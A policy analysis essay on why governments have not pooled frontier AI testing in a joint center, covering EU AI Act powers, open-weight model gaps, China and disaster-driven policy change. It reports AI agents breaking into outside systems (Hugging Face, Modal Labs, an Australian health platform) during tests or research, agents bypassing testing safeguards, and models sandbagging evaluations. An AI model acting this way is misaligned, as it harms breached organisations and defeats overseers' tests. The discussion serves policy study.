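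Governments can also accept a finding without first agreeing on a method, at least when the finding is that a model can do something. If testers get instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot, other experts can repeat the attempt and check the answer. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5 without waiting for an international standard for finding them. In July 2026, before the Network had any guidance on testing agents, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, which they found to be behind the leading American models in hacking.

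Agreement on methods matters much more when testers find nothing. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it too few tokens, chose poor prompts or failed to notice that it was underperforming on purpose. A government asked to rely on a negative result has good reason to ask how hard the testers tried. A center could therefore issue credible warnings long before it could credibly certify a model as safe.

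The lack of agreed methods is also a weak reason to call a center premature, because members could develop the methods there. In 1875, 17 states signed the Metre Convention, which created a jointly funded bureau near Paris to make and compare standards of length and mass. Its members adopted the new standard metre and kilogram 14 years later. The bureau's task was easier in some respects than an AI testing center's would be, because the quantities it measured did not change every few months and it did not have to keep secrets or get companies' permission.

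### How long will the obstacle last?

Some of the gaps should close fairly soon. The Network produced its first full guidance in about 20 months, and its members already have much of the material for a second document on agents. They could also settle purely technical questions, such as which statistics to report, without a change in policy.

The science of AI testing as a whole is unlikely to mature in the way that testing aircraft or medicines has, because the models keep changing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. AISI's own limits on computing and rules for internet access became outdated in about a year. Models may also become more aware of being tested as they learn more about how people test them. A government that waits for settled methods before joining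 a center could wait for as long as AI keeps improving.

The immaturity of the science of testing is a lasting problem but a weak obstacle to a joint center. It limits what a center could promise, and it would have justified starting small in 2024, with research on methods and tests of open-weight models. Britain still spent more than £60 million a year on a testing institute with the same scientific problems. If several governments wanted a joint center and had models to test in it, the state of the science would affect its design and first tasks more than whether they built it.

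## Why did other countries not build a joint center without the United States?

The Network's nine other members could have set up and funded a joint testing center without American permission, either before or after the Trump administration began denouncing global governance. They did not, so American reluctance to join can't be the whole explanation.

The first problem for a center without the United States would have been getting models to test. The leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are American. The center could have tested them before release only if the developers agreed, or if its members made access a condition of selling in their markets.

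### Would the developers agree?

Developers have shown little interest in an arrangement that leaves out their own government. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman proposed a forum where countries could set common standards. According to the Canadian outlet The Logic, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted the United States to lead any such effort. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

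Some of the companies' employees may feel differently. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) quotes an unnamed policy advocate who had met people working on frontier models in California. According to the advocate, these people worried that the American government was not "a reliable, good-faith actor" and hoped that middle powers would act. But this account is second-hand, and such employees rarely decide who gets access to a model.

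Britain would also risk losing access to models. A center would need AISI's testers and test sets more than anything else the members could contribute, but AISI's own access to models depends on American goodwill. If Britain moved that work into a body without the United States, its new partners could not replace any access it lost. No minister has given this as a reason, but when Liz Kendall said in April 2026 that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, she offered AISI's lessons and a guide to best practice, according to Reuters.

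### What can the EU demand?

The European Union is the only member of the Network that has tried to use the size of its market to gain access. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a developer |
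| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| 93 | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult a board of member states before testing a model. It can test if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. It can ask for source code and for access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means. AISI and CAISI have no comparable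 powers.

The AI Office has started with requests for information, sending the first formal ones on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The recipients reportedly included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the office found them insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three research and campaign groups were still urging it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

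These powers are weakest before a model is released, which is when governments most want test results. The Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption leaves the Commission without authority over a company's testing before release. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, and might have to if the US government prohibited something the EU required.

The EU still depends heavily on persuasion to get access to AI models, as the case of Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got the model in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). A spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the Commission's new powers (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).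 Anthropic had launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier.

The EU is also short of testers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, but companies are competing for the same people. Chris Canal, who runs a testing firm that has worked with the British government, told Axios that several of his official contacts had suddenly quit and moved to OpenAI (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, 2026).

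### Why would the EU want another center?

In some ways the AI Office is already a joint testing center. Twenty-seven countries fund it through a common budget, and it has its own staff and its own legal right to access models. It is primarily a regulator, and Article 92 does not guarantee every member state the full findings, but it is closer to the definition of a joint center than anything the Network has built. France and Germany might otherwise lead a European push for a center, but they would be paying for a second one.

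The Commission also has reason to run its own tests because it may need the results as evidence against a company, whose lawyers would look for flaws in the testers' methods. If the tests took place at a center the EU ran with Japan and Canada, the Commission would have to defend procedures it did not fully control.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission could appoint a joint center's staff as its independent experts, which would let the center use the EU's legal access. But the staff would be working on the Commission's behalf and for the purposes in the Act, so Japan and Canada could not count on seeing their findings.

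For now, the EU is developing its own way to test AI models. The AI Office has published a report on the qualifications that outside evaluators need, and it has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models (European Commission, *Call for participants*). Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. She warns that access alone would not be enough, because developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough.

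### Testing without permission

A center without the United States could still test any open-weight model. The strongest of these are mostly Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by months, not years. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measured it by finding the earlier closed model that each open one matched:

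| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

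However, models only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had ever recorded. The stronger Chinese model Kimi K3 followed in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. In a harder test, the models had to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models got far enough to run any code in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

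Testing open models is cheap, which makes a center affordable but also weakens the argument for sharing one. AISI estimates that one run of the 32-step attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. Even a nonprofit can do this work. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A center would be useful mainly for bringing together skilled testers and private test sets, which are much scarcer than computing power.

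### How useful is it to test months behind?

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", because defenders can use it to fix their systems before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Suppose an open model acquires a dangerous ability L months after a closed one, and a government learns of the danger d months after the closed model appears. It then has

L − d

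months to prepare. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. If the gap was 4 to 7 months, any government that read them had nearly all of that time.

A center that could test only open models would have to wait L months for one with the ability and then spend t months testing it, so d would be L + t. Its members' preparation time would be

L − (L + t) = −t

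A joint center without the United States would be a poor early-warning system, however good its staff, because its members would learn of a model's dangers months after criminals could download it.

Its findings could still be valuable for other reasons. A criminal may prefer an open model even if it is weaker, because anyone can remove its safeguards and no company monitors its use. Hospitals and banks deciding how much to spend on security need to know what such models can do. The center could also check, a few months later, whether AISI and the American developers had described an ability correctly, and its staff would be ready to test closed models if they ever got access.

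Governments already get some of this free from AISI and CAISI. They would have more need for a joint center of their own if those two stopped publishing, as CAISI reportedly did for a time in 2026, but the center could not replace the early warnings.

### Should China be a member?

Chinese developers could solve the timing problem for their own models by giving the center access before releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could in principle still have delayed the release. With Moonshot's help, testers could have had weeks instead of days.

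China has institutions that could take part. CEPA lists it among the countries that have founded AI safety institutes, but its main counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing bodies. It launched in February 2025 and includes Tsinghua University and a research academy under the industry ministry. Since 2023, China has also required companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public to carry out security assessments and register with the internet regulator. These checks deal largely with forbidden content and much less with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

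China is not in the Network, which grew out of a group of American allies and partners. The Chinese government has put its diplomatic effort into other projects. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would work mainly on governance and on sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries. It is unclear whether China would want to join a testing center.

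Chinese membership would make a center's reports harder for Beijing to dismiss, because Chinese scientists would have helped to write them. Beijing can easily reject an unfavourable report on a Chinese model from CAISI, whose instructions include pursuing American dominance of AI standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency has operated for decades with rival nuclear powers as members, which is partly why governments take its reports seriously.

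Including China would reduce trust within the center. Testers of dangerous capabilities have to share attack methods and ways around safeguards, and most of the Network's members would not share those with a Chinese state employee. Intelligence services would stop contributing, and American developers would almost certainly refuse to supply models. A center with China but without the United States might also seem to side with China in the rivalry between them, which would undo much of the legitimacy gained by including China.

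These drawbacks are smaller for a center that tests only open models, because it would hold fewer secrets. Full membership for China would probably still do more harm than good. Most of the benefits could come from a narrower arrangement in which Chinese developers supply early copies of their models and Chinese scientists can check the published results.

### Why do smaller powers want to pool resources for building models?

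Countries outside the United States and China are interested in pooling resources for AI, but most of their plans are for building models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the most detailed case for such a plan. It calls these countries "AI bridge powers" and argues that they must choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off, copy their data or raise their prices, and if they use less AI, their economies and armed forces fall behind.

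Abecassis and colleagues consider four options for countries other than the United States and China. A country that imports closed models could be cut off from them, open models are behind the frontier, and national champions duplicate one another's spending. They therefore recommend the fourth option, a partnership that pools computing power, researchers and data to build its own frontier models. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while the EU has about 5 per cent. Abecassis and colleagues also project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028.

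A European plan has similar aims. France, Germany and the European Commission intended to launch a Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026 as the world's best-funded nonprofit of its kind. The think tank CFG, which supports the initiative, expects it to invent more reliable models and suggests including Canada, Switzerland and Britain (CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*). CFG's earlier "CERN for AI" proposal was also mostly a plan for Europe to build its own models.

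Canada's government has adopted some of the same thinking. Its 2026 AI strategy, as quoted in Newswav's *Canada PM issues warning over AI and lays out strategy*, calls for a coalition of democracies "who pool research, talent, compute and procurement power", a list that does not include testing.

Carney's proposal for a Technology Stability Board is more concerned with safety. At the G7 he compared it to the Financial Stability Board, a small organisation in Basel that coordinates national financial regulators but leaves them to supervise banks. A similar board would not test models itself. On 3 December 2026 his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). When reporters asked him in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation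 and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, to develop safer AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*). That money, which is more than AISI spends in a year, is also for building AI.

These plans suggest that smaller powers worry more about losing access to AI than about not knowing how dangerous it is. The worry is reasonable, since Washington's export order led Anthropic to shut off two models in June 2026. Carney compared the dependence this revealed to the links between banks before the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). A domestic model would also bring jobs, tax revenue and bargaining power, while a testing center would mostly bring warnings about other countries' products. A coalition with its own frontier model could also test it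 without anyone's permission. But most of this evidence comes from think tanks and strategy documents, which may not reflect what ministers would fund.

Testing is a better use of limited money than competing to build advanced models. Brookings judges that no coalition of middle powers can come close to American or Chinese spending on AI, but AISI's yearly budget is only a little more than 1 per cent of the projected cost of a single training run in 2028. Smaller powers could afford to be among the best in the world at testing. Britain already is, though in 2026 it had difficulty getting access to the models it wanted to test.

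### When would it be worth the cost?

Nine members splitting a budget the size of AISI's would pay about £7 million each. Whether that is good value depends mainly on what the center could test.

If a joint center could test only open models, the case for it would be weak as long as AISI keeps publishing its results, because members would mostly be paying to repeat AISI's tests later. The case would be stronger if Chinese developers gave the center their models a few weeks before release, since no institute has a regular arrangement of that kind. The center could also focus on questions AISI has less reason to study, such as how well safeguards work in Korean or Kiswahili.

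The center would be far more useful if it could test closed models, but it would need laws to get access to them. If Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea adopted powers like the EU's, and all five required developers to submit models to the center before selling them in their markets, a developer that refused would lose several of its largest foreign markets at once. The EU would have to close the gap in its powers over unreleased models, and the other four would have to accept the risk of retaliation from Washington, which could still forbid American companies to comply.

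European leaders seem to prefer to wait for the United States rather than confront it. According to Uuk's summary of a November Financial Times article, the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact because it hoped the midterm elections had weakened Trump. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with the new Congress, though she expected it to take time.

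## Would a major incident lead governments to pool testing?

An election might soften American policy, as European leaders hope, but a disaster might do so sooner. If an AI system seriously harmed people in several countries, governments that now see little reason to share their testing could change their minds within weeks.

Political scientists call such an incident a focusing event. Their studies of how oil spills, earthquakes and reactor accidents affected government policy give some idea of when an incident leads to new institutions rather than only speeches.

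### When does a shock change policy?

*After Disaster* (1997), by Thomas Birkland, describes focusing events as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or signs of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials, so officials cannot manage the news first.

John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why a shock alone is rarely enough to change policy. In his account, officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals and the political mood shifts, largely independently of one another. Now and then the three come together and open a "policy window". The window usually closes before anyone can design something complicated, so the proposals that pass tend to be ones specialists already had ready.

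The American oil-spill law of 1990 is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil-spill bills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress then passed one in under 18 months. Through this law, the United States required double hulls on tankers entering its ports without waiting for other countries, and international shipping rules followed in 1992.

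For a shock to produce a joint testing center, four conditions would probably have to hold:

- The harm looks like something a joint center would have prevented, and not only like proof that AI is dangerous.
- Someone has already drafted a plan that covers money, staff, access to models and voting.
- The governments whose consent matters want the plan, or would pay a price for refusing it.
- Influential people push for it before attention moves on.

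Nobody had met the second condition by 2026. Scholars, companies and governments had proposed standards bodies, certifiers and coordinating organisations, but no government had published a design for a jointly funded testing center.

The fourth is also doubtful. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more policy change in the United States than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organized to press for particular measures. AI testing has its own specialists, but many of them work for the national institutes that a joint center would absorb.

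### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 partly test the theory. In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype could hack. The models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). People familiar with the investigation said the hack went on for days and OpenAI had not noticed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's agent also broke into a customer's account at a second company, Modal Labs, whose technology chief confirmed the breach in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

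An earlier incident became public afterwards. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

The incident that affected a government most directly happened in Australia. On 18 June an internal OpenAI model, assigned to research public health spending, got into a health care platform run by the Australian government and opened both public and non-public files. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a general public address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. He said that it had exposed no personal information and that there would be legal consequences, although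 no court has yet ruled on a hack of this kind.

Later in the year, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and character suggested that the attackers may have used AI tools, but the investigation was still going on.

These events fit Birkland's description only loosely. They were new and alarming, but they produced no images of destruction, and nobody is known to have died. The Australian public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened, so the company and the government both had time to prepare what to say.

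They also fail the first condition on the list. In Australia the agent was an internal model doing research, and in July OpenAI was running its own test. A joint center that received models shortly before their release would have received these too late to prevent either incident. To help, it would have needed far more intrusive access, to models that developers were still using only in-house. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British rules, including controls on internal use and enforceable containment.

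### What governments did next

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories mention AI systems that bypassed testing safeguards and got into real-world systems.

Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

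Such an institution might need testers to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the signatories do not propose that it test models itself, and they promise only to explore the idea. The second request is closer to the purpose of a joint center because it would give countries without a strong institute findings they could trust, though the signatories do not say who would produce them.

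By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, and the statement remained open for signature. Five of the Network's ten members appear on the Finnish list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. The two countries that produce nearly all frontier models do not, and neither does Britain, which has the most experienced testers outside the United States. (Albanese signed two days before he announced the Australian breach, so public anger about it can't explain the statement.)

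Britain preferred its own plan. Andy Burnham wanted to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described Britain's chosen role as honest broker. Burnham promised the UN General Assembly that he would work towards common principles and standards that would provide transparency and access, according to news agency reports carried in B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

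By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it has four parts: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. AISI is to write standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government hopes for agreement at the summit in November 2027 and has offered to share AISI's expertise with other countries. Sharing it would make AISI more useful to them, but Britain would still own the institute.

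The United States acted alone at first. In October, it demanded that developers report security incidents, which The Straits Times took as a sign that Trump's long-standing opposition to binding safety requirements was shifting.

After a summit in September, the American government also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". A working channel would let each country warn the other about a runaway model without giving either access to the other's tests.

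The Paris declaration of 9 November, which promised a public repository, dates from the same months. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and gives the Network a part in making results easier to compare. But developers are to meet standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the subjects that need urgent results, a word the Canadian version omits.

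Canada listed six governments and ten companies as signatories that day. The Dutch government lists nine governments, possibly because the declaration is open to new signatories. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement power. The declaration also sets no common limits on risk.

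| Response | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American demand for incident reports | National measure | Announced |
| British money for AI testing and cyber defence | National measure | In the Budget |
| British bill requiring reports of serious attacks within 24 hours | National measure | Not yet law |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | Shared rules, and an institution to "explore" | Signed, not binding |
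| American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel | Shared notification | Announced, few details |
| Paris declaration | Shared rules and a repository | Signed, not binding |
| Manchester Compact | Shared rules | Proposed for November 2027 |
| Joint testing center | Shared testing | No government has proposed one |

The money went to national measures, and none of the shared measures on the list has a budget. EconoTimes reported that the British Budget set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The government has not published AISI's share, but the total is more than ten times what the institute now spends in a year.

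The American lawmakers behind three of the strongest state laws on frontier AI safety called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

The incidents were not the only cause of this activity. When Burnham presented his plan at a parliamentary hearing, he read from a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Warnings from scientists and executives had also increased over the summer. Some of these measures might therefore have come without any hacks, and the incidents probably achieved less than the record suggests.

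### What did earlier disasters produce?

The first attempt to pool control of a dangerous technology after a shock began within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a first draft of the plan by American officials and scientists, had argued that an inspection-only body would fail because good scientists would not want to work there and its staff would know less than the people they inspected. A testing center would face the same problem with AI developers.

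The plan was detailed and had a powerful sponsor, which met two of the four conditions, but it failed on the third. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The Soviet Union also rejected broad inspection and the loss of its veto over penalties. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect against Soviet opposition.

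Congress had meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. It cut off nearly all sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Full cooperation resumed only under a 1958 treaty, after Britain had tested its own bombs.

The Chernobyl accident led to agreements much faster. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days after the reactor exploded in April 1986, until detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and the other covers emergency help. Negotiators could work quickly because the agency had issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years.

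Neither convention let foreigners inspect a reactor for safety. Another convention, in 1994, required countries to report on the safety of their plants and question one another's reports, but national regulators still inspect the plants.

COVID-19 killed millions of people, but members of the World Health Organization (WHO) did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the first cases. By then the United States had left the talks, and the negotiators had postponed the hardest part, a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Before the pandemic, members already had a duty to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO, which they had strengthened in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. In 2021, the WHO and Switzerland opened a small shared storage facility at a secure Swiss laboratory, where countries can choose to deposit virus samples.

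Pooled inspection and staff have followed a shock in a few cases:

| Shock | Result | Notification duty | Shared inspection or facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Baruch Plan | No | Proposed but never adopted |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions within five months | Yes | No |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | Wider powers for IAEA inspectors, 1997 | Countries must declare more | Yes, in countries that accept them |
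| Cyberattacks on Estonia, 2007 | Cyber defence center in Tallinn, 2008 | No | Yes, for research and training |
| Euro area banking crisis, 2012 | Joint supervision of the largest banks, 2014 | Banks report to the joint supervisor | Yes |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic agreement, 2025 | Already existed | A voluntary store of samples |

Banking supervision in the euro area is the strongest example of frightened governments cooperating rather than only looking after themselves. Euro area countries had resisted giving up supervision of their own banks. In 2012 several governments needed help to rescue their banks, and the countries that would have to pay insisted on proper supervision first. The European Central Bank took over supervision of about 120 of the largest banks in November 2014, and its inspectors work in joint teams with national ones.

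The Tallinn center is closer in size to what a testing center might be. Estonia proposed it in 2004 without much success. A year after a wave of cyberattacks hit the country's banks, newspapers and government websites, seven NATO members agreed to fund and staff it. This is almost exactly what Kingdon's theory predicts. But the center mainly does research, training and exercises, which require no company's permission and few of its members' secrets.

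In all three cases with a yes in the last column, the members built on an organisation that already had staff and money: the IAEA, the European Central Bank or NATO. The Network has no staff or money. In the banking case, the countries with money also wanted something in return. The equivalent for AI would be a country that could refuse developers something they badly wanted, such as access to its market, until they opened their models to joint inspection.

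Burnham has taken the response to the 2008 financial crisis as his model. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, notes that Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, brought rich countries together after the crash to strengthen financial regulation. Their main new institution, the Financial Stability Board, is also Carney's model, and it leaves supervision to each country. Even if governments fully succeeded in copying that model for AI, they would have better rules but no joint testing center.

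### Which incidents would push governments together?

A government compares what it would gain from joint tests, beyond what its own tests could tell it, with the risk it sees in sharing. Call the gain g and the risk r. An incident changes both, and the government prefers pooling afterwards if

g + Δg > r + Δr

An incident can make testing seem far more important without adding much to the benefit of pooling it, because a government with good testers, such as the United States, can do more of its own testing. Australia, which learned from an email that an American model had been inside its systems, has more to gain from pooling.

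Accidents are the kind of incident most likely to lead governments to pool testing. No government wants another country's model out of control in its hospitals, and sharing information about an accident reveals little that an enemy could use. Even so, an affected country would first want a prompt warning and an explanation. Aviation investigators can explain a crash without a common facility. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered may take part. A similar rule for AI would have let Australian investigators examine OpenAI's records alongside American officials. Pooled testing might come later, if the investigators concluded that better tests would have prevented the accident.

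A disaster caused by criminals using an open-weight model would be a better argument for a joint center than an equally bad one involving a closed model. Barrientos, in *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies*, described one attacker who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models to break into nine Mexican agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attack reportedly exposed data on 195 million citizens, a figure that exceeds Mexico's population and so probably counts some people more than once. When a criminal uses a closed model, the victim's government can ask the company to block the account and the police to find the attacker. With an open-weight model, there is no account to block. Every government faces the same download, none has a secret copy to protect, and a shared team could test it for all of them.

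Theft of model weights would have the opposite effect. Investigators would first ask who had a copy, and a center with employees from ten countries would be an obvious suspect. Secrecy also tends to start with the company. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and took product secrets, but no model weights. The company told its staff and board but not the public. If spies stole a frontier model, Washington would almost certainly cut the number of people with access. It would have some reason to warn allies about what the stolen model could do, since the thieves would already know, but it could do so without letting anyone else run the tests.

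American behaviour in 2026 supports this expectation. That summer, before any major theft or attack, the administration was already restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively. Fortune (2026) described the process as having few rules and little transparency. A jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow had led the administration to block all foreigners from using two models.

An attack by another state would lead allies to cooperate more closely and other governments to cooperate less. Estonia got its center after such an attack, and an attack on Britain, Canada or Australia would probably lead the United States to share more information with all three. Members without intelligence ties to Washington, such as Kenya, might get less than before. The result could be a joint center for three or four countries.

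Attacks can also damage trust among allies. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, shut down computers across Britain's health service. It relied on a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for its own use until someone stole and published the tool that exploited it. That November the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose. Britain described its own rules a year later, and the two countries did not create a joint body to make these decisions.

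Of all major incidents, a failure at a test site would most hurt the prospects of a joint center. When agents acted against outsiders during a test at AISI in July, the institute fixed its own controls and continued. Had those agents shut down a hospital, developers would have stopped lending models with weakened safeguards, and ministers might have ended the tests. Someone would surely have proposed moving all such work to one very secure site, which is a good idea on the merits, but a ministry in trouble over one laboratory is unlikely to send its next model to one that hasn't been built. If the failure happened at an existing joint center, ten governments would have to answer to their voters for an institution that none of them controlled.

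### Was 2026 too mild a test?

Skeptics can point out that the world has already had warnings and that no government responded by proposing a joint center. They also doubt that the milder plans will succeed. Politico's analysis listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable as obstacles to the Manchester Compact. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that British ministers had not agreed how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. If all goes well, G20 leaders will approve the compact 14 months after Burnham announced his plan at the UN, whereas the Chernobyl conventions took five months. Burnham has conceded that governments may have to start on safeguards before the summit.

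A deeper objection is that fear makes governments rely on institutions they already control. In an emergency, a minister calls the national institute, which responds the same day and gets a larger budget the next year. Each incident handled this way makes the institute more valuable to its government and harder to give up.

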